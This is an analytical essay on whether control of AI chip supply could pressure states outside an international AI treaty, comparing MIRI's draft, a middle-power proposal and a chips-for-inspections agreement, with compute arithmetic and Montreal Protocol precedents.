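# Control of AI chip supply as leverage over states outside an AI treaty

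## What an AI haven must import, and how much computing a frontier model takes

A few companies in a few countries make the processors used to train AI, and the governments of those countries can decide who may buy them. Since 2022 the United States has used this power mainly against China, by requiring sellers to get an export license before shipping controlled chips to particular buyers or countries. People who want an international treaty on AI also see this power as leverage over states that don't join. The treaty would bind only its members, so a company could move a forbidden project to a non-member. A non-member that hosts AI development the treaty forbids or limits is called an AI haven.

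Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, drafted such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They believe a halt must cover every country to work. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A pact between the United States and China that nobody enforced elsewhere would last perhaps a couple of years before the next developer reached the same point.

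A single state's refusal prevents universal membership in an AI treaty. Controlling the chip supply may be a way around this, because a state that cannot get chips can do little harm outside the treaty.

### How an AI haven differs from a financial haven

A small country can become a financial haven mostly by passing laws that set low taxes on foreign income, protect secrecy and let foreigners register companies quickly. It also needs courts that investors trust and links to banks abroad. The Cayman Islands have more registered companies than residents, and their financial industry needed hardly any imported goods.

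A government that wanted to host a forbidden training run could change its laws quickly, but it would still need thousands of specialized computers, a building with enough electricity and cooling for them, and people to keep them working. Almost no country can make the computers itself.

Financial havens are vulnerable too, because they depend on links to foreign banks. In 2010 the US Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act, which put a 30 percent withholding tax on many payments from the United States to foreign banks that would not report their American customers. Most banks, including those in havens, chose to report. Banks need access to the dollar system every day, so the threat of cutting them off remains effective. An imported chip, by contrast, keeps working whatever the seller later decides. An AI haven is therefore harder to set up than a financial haven, but also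 harder to close once it has its chips.

### From the lithography machine to the running cluster

Accelerators, or AI chips, are processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. Their supply chain starts in the Netherlands with ASML, the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. Chipmakers also need equipment to lay down, etch and inspect the layers of a chip, and most of it comes from a few American and Japanese firms.

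TSMC, in Taiwan, uses this equipment to make about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, the kind that do the calculating. As of 2025, most AI chips were made with versions of a single TSMC process, the five-nanometer node, which probably only two or three plants could run.

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the accelerators that TSMC makes. Google, one of its competitors, designs its own accelerator, the TPU, with Broadcom. *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, reported in November that Broadcom had doubled its shipments of TPU computing power in one quarter (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). A buyer refused by one designer could in principle turn to another, but the designers depend on the same Taiwanese factories.

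After fabrication, TSMC or a packaging contractor mounts the processor beside high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory an AI chip needs to run at full speed. Two South Korean companies and one American company dominate production of this memory. Contract manufacturers, most of them Taiwanese, build the packaged chips into servers. The data center's operator then connects the servers with fast networking and supplies power and cooling, which involves more companies and countries.

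So no single government controls the whole supply chain. The United States claims legal authority over many chips that foreign factories make with American software or equipment, but it needs partners to control the rest of the chain. *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* (Park, 2026) argues that the United States cannot substantially slow China without the allies that make memory chips and chipmaking equipment, and that those allies bear uneven costs. When the United States persuaded Japan to restrict equipment exports in 2023, some officials and executives in Tokyo feared that China would retaliate and that Japanese firms would lose Chinese customers. A treaty coalition that relied on chip control would have to keep the same governments cooperating, possibly for decades.

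The finished machines are concentrated too. Bogaart and colleagues cite Epoch AI's count that 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has been installed in the United States and about 10 percent in China, which leaves roughly 18 percent for all other countries combined.

### When control of a supply gives leverage

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman gave the chokepoint idea its current form in their 2019 article *Weaponized Interdependence*. They studied networks such as SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange international transfers. These networks tend to grow around a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and can shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Iran was shut out in this way in 2012, when SWIFT disconnected Iranian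 banks to comply with European sanctions. In the chip trade, a chokepoint is a stage of the supply chain with so few suppliers that they, or their governments, can cut a buyer off.

Leverage is the power to change a state's conduct by withholding or offering something it cannot easily get elsewhere. A chokepoint gives leverage only if the target depends on the good, has no other supplier, and believes the threat is real. The target must also believe supplies will resume if it complies, because otherwise it has no reason to comply.

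China shows that these conditions don't always occur together. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the most advanced chip China could buy under license was Nvidia's second-tier H200, and that Chinese buyers had placed few orders while China built up its own chip industry. He also thought that industry was probably many years behind (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Epoch AI's researchers found China more exposed than the United States to disruption of the semiconductor supply chain, according to Stewart's October summary in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). China still depends on foreign supply, but its government seems willing to make sacrifices to reduce that dependence, so a threat to withhold chips it is already turning down gives little leverage.

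Most possible havens have no chip industry to build up, so they meet the first two conditions far more clearly than China does. The third condition depends on the supplier. Park points to reports that Trump administration officials disagreed over whether Nvidia should keep selling China the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and argues that such disputes make American controls less credible. A state that sees suppliers change their rules every few months may decide to wait for the next change.

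Governments can use a chokepoint in two ways, and one depends much less than the other on whether the target state believes the supplier's threats. That one is denial, which means refusing supply so that a state cannot do something, whether or not it changes its policy. Denial works even on a government that thinks the supplier is bluffing, as long as the chips do not arrive. But it gives that government no reason to cooperate and a strong reason to look for smugglers or rival suppliers.

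Conditional access means supplying a state with chips only while it meets agreed conditions. This gives the state something to lose, but it also puts accelerators in a country whose conduct is in doubt, and they stay there if the agreement breaks down. Suppliers can reduce this risk by letting the state use chips in another country over a network, since the owner can end this remote access at any time. Remote access also needs supervision, or a developer in a non-member state could rent the computing it cannot import.

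### Stock and flow

Export controls affect the new chips a state can obtain each year (its flow), but not the chips it already holds (its stock).

How much that matters depends on what the controls are for. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, which means it doubles every nine months. If total capacity grows at the same rate, about 60 percent of it is less than a year old. If a country's chip imports stopped today, its share of world capacity would fall to two fifths of its present level after one year and to about a sixth after two, even if none of its chips failed. That is a large and fast effect for a government that wants to stay ahead of a rival.

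A treaty ceiling, by contrast, sets an absolute amount of computing. If a thousand chips can complete a forbidden training run in a month, they can do it again the next month, however many chips the rest of the world has bought in the meantime. Accelerators work for a few years, so a stock without new supply does shrink, but the state can use the chips until they fail.

### The arithmetic of a training run

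Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the size of the run is the total number of them. An H100 can perform a little under 10^15 FLOP per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. In practice it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and 40 percent of the maximum is a reasonable working assumption. One day's work for one chip is then:

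10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP

Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A run of that size takes about 29,000 chip-days, and a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 2.9 million.

Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The best recent evidence on the leading American models comes from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, McCandlish wrote in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each, and many took far less. These included models that had pushed the frontier of capabilities.

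Some models probably took more. In a discussion of the figures on the forum LessWrong, started by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov thought McCandlish's wording did not rule out that Anthropic's strongest models lie above the line. He guessed 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Fable 5.0 and about 1.5 × 10^27 for a larger model whose training Anthropic has postponed until January 2027. The last two rows of the table below are based on these outsider's guesses.

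The table converts each size into a number of H100s. The final column uses the 2025 price from Scher and colleagues, about $500,000 for 16 chips, and excludes the building, networking and electricity.

| Training run | Chip-days | H100s needed for 4 weeks | H100s needed for 12 weeks | Price of the chips for a 12-week run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 29,000 | 1,000 | 350 | $11 million |
| 4 × 10^24 FLOP (DeepSeek-R1) | 117,000 | 4,200 | 1,400 | $44 million |
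| 10^26 FLOP | 2.9 million | 105,000 | 35,000 | $1.1 billion |
| 3 × 10^26 FLOP (guess for Claude Fable 5.0) | 8.8 million | 310,000 | 105,000 | $3.3 billion |
| 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP (guess for a 2027 model) | 44 million | 1.6 million | 520,000 | $16 billion |

All of these numbers are rough. An H100 works about twice as fast at 8-bit precision, which would halve the numbers. Newer chips are more powerful, so analysts add up different chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one H100. But developers also run many experiments before the final training run, and a new team with poorly connected machines would do worse than 40 percent, both of which would raise the numbers.

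The largest clusters could quickly complete even the training run in the third row. By mid-2025, Elon Musk's xAI had about 200,000 accelerators at its Colossus site in Memphis. If each performed like an H100, they could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks and one of 10^24 in under four hours. American companies planned one-gigawatt sites for 2026. Each H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, so a gigawatt would power about 700,000 of them.

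The gap between the first and third rows matters most for chip control. A haven training a model of 10^26 FLOP in three months would have to import about 35,000 H100s, spend over a billion dollars and find nearly 50 megawatts of power. Suppliers and intelligence agencies have a good chance of noticing that. Scher and colleagues call verification practical partly because frontier development takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips, and they are right for models of this size. But their own ceiling is much lower. About 350 H100s would reach it in twelve weeks, and they would fit into 44 ordinary eight-chip servers.

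A model of given ability also takes fewer chips to train as methods improve. Nesov guesses that training methods new in 2026 cut the computing needed to about a third. If so, a model as strong as Fable 5.0 would now take 10^26 FLOP instead of 3 × 10^26, and 35,000 chips for twelve weeks instead of 105,000. backslashN considered McCandlish's disclosure very bad news for any agreement that relies on monitoring computing power, since clusters too small for anyone to monitor might soon be enough, or might already be. Nesov replied that this depends on how much computing the more dangerous abilities require, which nobody knows. Even so, a fixed ceiling permits stronger models every year, and a coalition that lowers the ceiling to keep up has to track ever smaller groups of chips.

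Better training methods loosen a limit on FLOP, but they would not loosen a limit on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on this measure. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied with Anthropic's own loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but listed drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. Inspectors would have to test a model to check its loss, and a non-member has no duty to let them, whereas other governments can at least try to count chips from outside.

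### Where diplomacy stands

No binding treaty of this kind exists as of December 2026, and the two governments that would have to lead one have agreed on much less. When Donald Trump received Xi Jinping in Washington in September, they set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which both governments now call "super intelligence", and agreed to open a channel for AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet on both points. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote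 that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump told NBC that both favored "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. He promised the same day not to allow strong regulation of AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said the leaders agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions, AsiaOne reported. This agreement concerns the use of AI and does not limit training.

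Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced accelerators, including those in foreign data centers where Chinese companies can rent computing power. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the disputes the leaders left open. So China, the partner the United States would most need for an AI treaty, is for now the main target of American chip controls.

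Suppose Washington and Beijing nevertheless agreed on a limit. Their two countries have received about 82 percent of the AI computing capacity delivered since 2022, and the remaining chokepoints in the chip supply chain are in a few places such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Would this group still need every other government to sign, or would controlling the chips be enough?

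## Draft treaties that would deny AI chips to non-members

Several researchers have drafted agreements whose members would sell AI chips only to countries that accept the same rules. The idea goes back at least to the draft *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), whose preamble supports efforts to safeguard the production and trade of powerful AI hardware. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed that the United States, China and any other country with advanced chip factories negotiate the agreement. These countries would then restrict exports of high-end hardware to countries that had not signed, while signatories could get technical help managing their AI systems.

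Three later proposals go into more detail. Each relies on a different group of countries to start it.

### The MIRI draft's limits on training and chips

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published their draft treaty in November 2025. The United States and China would run the agreement through a two-member Executive Council, which could act only if both agreed. Other countries could join as ordinary members, and the council could add seats later. MIRI's *Summary* describes the draft as a bilateral agreement because these two countries lead the world in AI by a wide margin.

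Members would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would have to submit their code and training data in advance and get approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the data center. Smaller runs would need no permission.

The agreement would set a stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of models that existed when it began. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of these. Scher and colleagues see no way to stop people using them, so they try to limit how far anyone can improve them. An AI haven with about 350 H100s would need twelve weeks to train a new model with 10^24 FLOP, but little more than a week to add 10^23 FLOP of training to a published model.

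Members would also have to keep any cluster of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s at a registered site that inspectors can monitor. They would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. Chips would count as one cluster if they were in the same place, were connected by a fast network or worked together on a task, so an owner could not avoid the rule by spreading them over several buildings.

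### Who could buy chips and the machines that make them

A technical agency would approve and track every sale of AI chips. Sales between members would have a presumption of approval, meaning the agency would allow them unless it found a reason to refuse. Sales to non-members would have a presumption of denial, so the seller would need a strong case for an exception.

Members would also need the agency's permission to sell non-members any other chip made with the 28-nanometer process or a newer one. Manufacturers have used that process since about 2011, and the rule would cover the main processors in phones and laptops and many chips in cars. Even a government with no plans to train AI would have a reason to join. But the agency would have to supervise trade in billions of ordinary chips as well as the much smaller trade in accelerators, and Scher and colleagues do not explain when it should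 grant permission.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The draft has nearly the same trade rules. Its 15-member council would consist of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. Smaller countries might prefer this arrangement, but a majority could overrule the United States and China, which would make those two less willing to sign.

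Both texts treat chipmaking equipment more strictly than chips, even when the buyer is a member. The notes on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website explain that AI chips typically last only a few years, while a factory can produce them for many, so a country might join, build a chip industry with imported machines, and then leave. Sales of equipment would therefore have no presumption of approval, and the agency would first assess the risk of the buyer diverting the machines or withdrawing from the treaty. In the MIRI draft, the United States and China would both have to agree to each sale.

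### How long 16 H100s would take

Scher and colleagues chose the limit of 16 partly because few individuals own that many H100s. Such a cluster would also take a long time to reach the banned level. At 16-bit precision and 40 percent of maximum speed, one H100 performs about 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP a day, so:

16 × 3.4 × 10^19 ≈ 5.5 × 10^20 FLOP per day

10^24 ÷ (5.5 × 10^20) ≈ 1,800 days, or about five years

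Scher and colleagues calculate that a secret project would take two years, assuming it uses 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the speed, and runs at 50 percent of maximum speed. Even two years is a long time for such a project, and its methods would be out of date by the end.

The limit protects less against someone who combines small clusters. Twenty-two clusters of 16 H100s contain about 350 chips, which could reach 10^24 FLOP in twelve weeks. Owners in member countries would not have to register clusters this small, although governments would make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales that might supply a larger one. A smuggler could buy chips in small lots and ship them to a haven.

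Finding 350 chips in a haven would be hard. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily find a data center with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect searches to become quite difficult below 100. The haven's 350 chips would fall between those last two sizes.

### Rented chips and penalties

Neither text stops non-members from renting chips in member countries. The chips would stay at a monitored site, where inspectors could check a foreign customer's training runs the same way as a domestic customer's.

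The notes on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website suggest that members could go further if they needed to, by refusing to rent chips to non-members or stopping them from using AI models over the internet. It makes sense to keep this option because a non-member's researchers could obey every limit on training and still rent chips to run a strong model that helps them design better training methods. Scher and colleagues consider it much harder to check that nobody is using an existing model for dangerous work than to detect the training of a new one.

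If members had credible evidence that a state was conducting or about to begin forbidden development, they would normally start with trade or asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, a member could sabotage the project through a cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them by military force. That member would have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

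These penalties would also apply to non-members, although under international law a treaty cannot impose duties on a state that has not consented to it. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs", and few lawyers would describe a training run that way. The Security Council can authorize force on broader grounds, but any of its five permanent members can veto the decision.

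### An agreement that middle powers could start

The MIRI draft cannot take effect until the United States and China agree to it. Eva B. and co-authors tried to avoid this requirement in *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, a summary of their proposal on the forum LessWrong. They argue that a middle power can neither win a race to superintelligence nor make a superpower stop. It may then ally itself with one superpower and hope that its ally wins and respects its sovereignty, a strategy they call the "Vassal's Wager". They think middle powers would do better to act together.

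Under the draft treaties, members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them. The drafts cite the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) among their precedents. The import limits would give members some leverage even if they made no chips, because AI companies in non-member states would lose customers. But the strongest AI services are American, so members would also lose access to the best products as long as the United States stayed outside the treaty.

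As a non-member's research became more dangerous, the penalties would rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and then complete economic isolation. Members would agree in advance which research triggered which penalty. They would all impose it at once, which would make it harder for a superpower to single out one of them for retaliation. In extreme cases, they would treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim the right of self-defense, the legal step the MIRI draft leaves uncertain.

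The agreement would take effect once its signatories accounted for at least 20 percent of both world GDP and world population. Until then, governments could sign to show they were willing to take part, without taking on its burdens or provoking a superpower. The European Union and India together would just meet both thresholds, with roughly 21 percent of world output and 23 percent of the population. They would also control one chokepoint in the chip supply chain, because ASML is in the Netherlands.

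The tests do not account for the chip supply chain, however. The European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan together have more than a quarter of world output and most of the chokepoints, but less than a tenth of the population. They could not bring the agreement into force without India or several other populous countries. A coalition with no important chip supplier could pass both tests.

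Eva B. and co-authors expect the coalition to grow because each new member leaves outsiders worse off. Eventually one superpower might join in order to isolate another, and the last one outside would face the rest of the world alone. This step is the hardest to believe, because a superpower that joined would have to stop its own most advanced projects while its rival kept all the chips it already had. Eva B. and co-authors accept that even complete isolation may fail once superpowers believe superintelligence is within reach.

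The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, doubts that the plan could get that far. He attributes it to two AI safety organizations, Conjecture and ControlAI, and praises it as an honest account of what such a ban would take, including threats to sabotage an ally's critical digital infrastructure. But he sees no way the US government would let another country dictate its AI policy, because resisting such pressure wins votes at home and American leaders regard control over AI as a strategic necessity. Michael Kratsios of the White House has warned that dialogue with China must not drift toward global governance, which supports Leicht's view. If the United States stayed outside the treaty, small havens could also keep buying American chips.

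### Chips in return for inspections

The third proposal, Haydn Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, starts with the countries that already control chip supply. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) models the agreement on Article III of the NPT, which allows exports of nuclear material and equipment only to countries that accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A new International AI Agency would set similar safeguards for the largest training runs, and the supplier countries would sell large numbers of advanced chips only to states that complied.

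Access would be conditional, so suppliers could reconsider a refusal if the state corrected its conduct. Belfield thinks suppliers would have their own reasons to refuse a "compute haven", because the haven would undercut their security, regulations and companies.

The agreement would develop in four phases:

1. Every advanced chip gets a unique identifier, and sellers report each transfer to a registry. Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough to begin: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
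2. A record of custody shows who is responsible for each chip, and auditors make random checks. If a chip goes missing, the last holder on record has to answer for it.
3. Manufacturers build controls into the chips. One control would estimate a chip's location from how long it takes to answer a coded message. Another would slow or stop a chip unless it kept receiving a valid certificate.
4. Suppliers withhold chips from states that do not take part in the agency's safeguards.

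Belfield wants to control far fewer chips than Scher and colleagues do. He and his co-authors estimated that state-of-the-art AI chips make up about one in 400,000 of all chips. Controlling only those chips would be manageable for inspectors, but it would give suppliers no leverage over a country that only wanted ordinary chips.

Belfield also argues that states cannot usefully stockpile advanced chips, because new generations soon make them obsolete. Scher and colleagues disagree and want governments to find old chips too, because they think the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. They disagree because they assume different limits. Belfield's is a threshold of about 10^26 FLOP that rises with the frontier, so old chips gradually matter less. The MIRI limit stays at 10^24 FLOP unless the agency changes it, so old chips remain useful for forbidden runs.

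Belfield lists three drawbacks. The rules would encourage smuggling and attempts to build rival supply chains. Large chip importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent them, as some countries resent the NPT for dividing states into those that may have nuclear weapons and those that may not. China might also see the agreement as hostile, although, unlike current American controls, it would offer China a way to regain access to chips.

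He considered the first problem small because most assessments he knew of found little diversion. Scher and colleagues later estimated that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month if gathered in one place.

### The smallest coalition that controls supply

Belfield names the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea as supplier states. By his count, many stages of the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. The goods that nuclear suppliers control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. A nuclear cartel therefore needs many more governments than a chip cartel.

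Of the five states, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would be the most urgent members. They are home to the main companies outside China that can make advanced processors (TSMC, Samsung and Intel) and high-bandwidth memory (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron). If these three governments cooperated, a haven would soon have trouble buying new accelerators. The Netherlands and Japan mainly supply chipmaking equipment. Their cooperation would keep rival factories from opening in later years but would do little to stop factories that already have their machines.

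Whether China must join depends on how low the ceiling is. Scher and colleagues mention CloudMatrix 384, made by the Chinese company Huawei, as an example of a cluster that inspectors would have to monitor. It has roughly the computing capacity of 300 H100s. A haven that bought one could reach 10^24 FLOP in about fourteen weeks, but it would need more than a hundred to reach 10^26 FLOP in twelve weeks. So the five suppliers might control access to the largest training runs without China, but they could not enforce the MIRI ceiling if China sold its chips freely.

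| State that stays outside | What a haven could get from it | Effect on the three proposals |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Nvidia's chips, memory from Micron and rented computing | The MIRI draft cannot start. The Secure Chips Agreement loses its leader. The middle powers could start but could not deny chips to anyone. |
| China | Chinese accelerators | The MIRI draft cannot start. The other two can, but havens could still train models above 10^24 FLOP. |
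| Taiwan | Most of the world's advanced processors | None can control new chips unless Taiwan accepts the rules in some other way. |
| South Korea | Memory from two of the three main makers, and processors from Samsung | Chip supplies reach havens within a short time. |
| Netherlands | Lithography machines | A rival factory becomes possible, but it would take years to build. |
| Japan | Other chipmaking equipment and materials | A rival factory becomes easier to equip, but only over several years. |

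The middle-power agreement has no fixed group of suppliers. To control the chip supply, it would need at least Taiwan and South Korea, and both would have to defy the United States, which they depend on for their defense. Even then, it could do little to limit American AI training, because American companies already have so many chips. The coalition would have to rely on other kinds of economic pressure against the United States.

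China claims Taiwan and would probably refuse to let it sign the treaty as a state. The MIRI draft sets a presumption of denial for equipment sales to non-members, so ASML would need an exception to supply Taiwan's chip factories, the most important in the world. Scher and colleagues suggest following a precedent from nuclear policy. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States. A similar arrangement could place TSMC's factories under the AI agreement without Taiwan formally joining.

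### Whether the United States and China could bring in everyone else

Scher and colleagues believe that a coalition led by the United States and China, if it were seriously worried about superintelligence, could bring in other potential developers or suppress their work enough to remove the threat. In a LessWrong post on states that stay outside, MIRI's technical governance team points out that most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on the United States, China or both for trade and technology. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes, and richer members would help poorer ones pay the costs. Non-members would lose access to chips and might face import bans on their AI services.

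This is a plausible bargain for most countries. They have no prospect of training a frontier model, so they would give up little by promising not to. But the United States and China do not control chip supply by themselves. When the MIRI team claims that outsiders would find it virtually impossible to make advanced AI hardware, it assumes that the two countries' "close allies" join too, and the allies that make processors and memory would be essential.

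The coalition would also need to do better than the NPT. That treaty has 191 parties, yet India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea acquired them after leaving. Scher and colleagues consider a single superintelligence built by a non-member as dangerous as a large nuclear war. By that standard, a treaty with the NPT's record would have failed four times. Scher and colleagues are therefore confident partly because the coalition would use sabotage and military force if a state obtained chips anyway.

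The MIRI team also describes several ways non-members could weaken the agreement before any of them built a superintelligence, such as continuing research on chips and training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability has fallen threefold each year. If that continued, 16 H100s could match the result of a present-day 10^24 FLOP run in about 20 months after one year of progress, under seven months after two, and about ten weeks after three. A non-member with few chips and experts would probably progress more slowly, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. The MIRI team thinks such a state would need many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage in computing, but it could exceed a fixed ceiling well before then.

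Researchers might also move to non-member states. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier work, so a non-member state could gain a great deal by hiring a few dozen of them. The draft would forbid members' citizens from assisting banned research anywhere, and the MIRI team wants those who do so abroad to risk arrest. The draft would also fund other research jobs for former AI developers, much as governments set up the International Science and Technology Center in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. Chip control would help too, because researchers can do less in a country without accelerators.

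A member could also secretly pay for research in a non-member state. Companies in havens could charge less because they wouldn't have to pay for inspections, so companies elsewhere might lobby their governments not to join. Smaller countries might also hesitate to join because monitoring costs would be high relative to their economies. The MIRI team expects monitoring costs to be highest at the beginning, when a few members would have to watch many non-members.

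### Joining, importing chips and leaving

A state could also join to obtain chips and then withdraw. The MIRI draft would require it to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, to remove its large clusters and chipmaking equipment or destroy them under supervision. If it later tried to develop superintelligence, members could impose the same penalties on it as on any non-member. The council could also cap the world's annual production of AI chips to prevent any member from building up a large reserve before leaving.

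All this assumes that the departing state follows the procedure. North Korea left the NPT and built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. An AI haven would need much less time. If a member legally imported 10,000 H100s and then expelled the inspectors, it could complete a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP in about three days, or in about seven hours with 100,000 chips. The strict rules on equipment would stop it from making chips for years, but the looser rules on chips would already have let it import enough for the run.

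Scher and colleagues considered dismantling all existing chips and their supply chain, after which a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure. They decided against it because the world would lose the benefits of permitted AI, and because they expect other governments to detect a violation and intervene. Those governments would have only days to act, so they would need to have agreed on a response beforehand.

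Scher and colleagues also list stronger safeguards that they left out of their draft treaty. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters. Manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licenses. They estimate that suitable hardware controls would take another two to five years to develop. Members could also place important clusters in third countries that would confiscate them if the owner withdrew from the treaty. Suppliers could offer a small state with doubtful intentions only remote access to data centers abroad.

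## Trade bans on non-members in the ozone and chemical weapons treaties

The draft AI treaties take their trade rules partly from older treaties. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 both require members to withhold certain goods from non-members. Nearly every state has joined both, but it is hard to tell whether the trade bans persuaded any of them to join.

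### What Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol bans

The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronic circuits. Members first agreed to halve their production and consumption of the main CFCs by 1998. They later required rich countries to stop almost completely by the end of 1995. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year got ten more years.

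A ton of CFCs does the same damage wherever someone releases it, so companies could have undone the members' cuts by moving their factories to non-members. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) describes the trade rules as a way to prevent such moves and encourage every country to join.

The rules are in Article 4 of the treaty. The current text, UNEP's *Article 4* on the website of the UN Environment Programme, covers five kinds of trade with non-members:

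1. **Imports of the chemicals.** From 1 January 1990, members had to ban imports of the main CFCs and of halons, which are used in fire extinguishers. A factory in a non-member state lost its customers in member states.
2. **Exports of the chemicals.** From 1 January 1993, members had to stop selling these chemicals to non-members.
3. **Products that contain them.** Members drew up a list that included refrigerators, car air conditioners, most spray cans and portable fire extinguishers. It took effect in May 1992, and members that had not objected had a year to ban imports of these products.
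4. **Products made with them but not containing them.** Members had to decide by 1994 whether a ban was feasible. Their expert panel advised against it in 1993 because detecting the tiny traces would cost far more than the benefit to the ozone layer, and they dropped the idea.
5. **Technology and finance.** Members must discourage exports of technology for making or using the chemicals, and may not subsidize exports of equipment that would help produce them.

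The 1987 version of UNEP's *Article 4* banned only developing-country members from exporting to non-members. Rich exporters faced an accounting rule instead. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a country that made 100 tons and exported 20 had consumed 80. From 1993 it could no longer subtract exports to non-members, so if the 20 tons went to non-members, they counted against its own limit. This gave exporters a reason to persuade their customers' governments to join. Later amendments extended the export ban to every member.

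Article 4 also lets members trade with a non-member if a meeting of the members finds that the state obeys the treaty's limits and has reported the data to prove it. UNEP's *Decision IV/17C* page lists a decision that applied this exemption to Colombia, which joined in December 1993. A similar clause in an AI treaty would let Taiwan trade with members if it followed the rules, even though China would probably prevent it from signing.

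### How membership grew

The table uses the joining dates in the International Trade Centre's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*.

| Year | New members | Total | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 29 | 29 | |
| 1989 | 22 | 51 | The treaty takes effect |
| 1990 | 12 | 63 | The import ban begins, and members agree to pay poorer states' costs |
| 1991 | 11 | 74 | China joins |
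| 1992 | 22 | 96 | South Korea and India join |
| 1993 | 33 | 129 | The bans on exports and on listed products begin |
| 1994 | 16 | 145 | |

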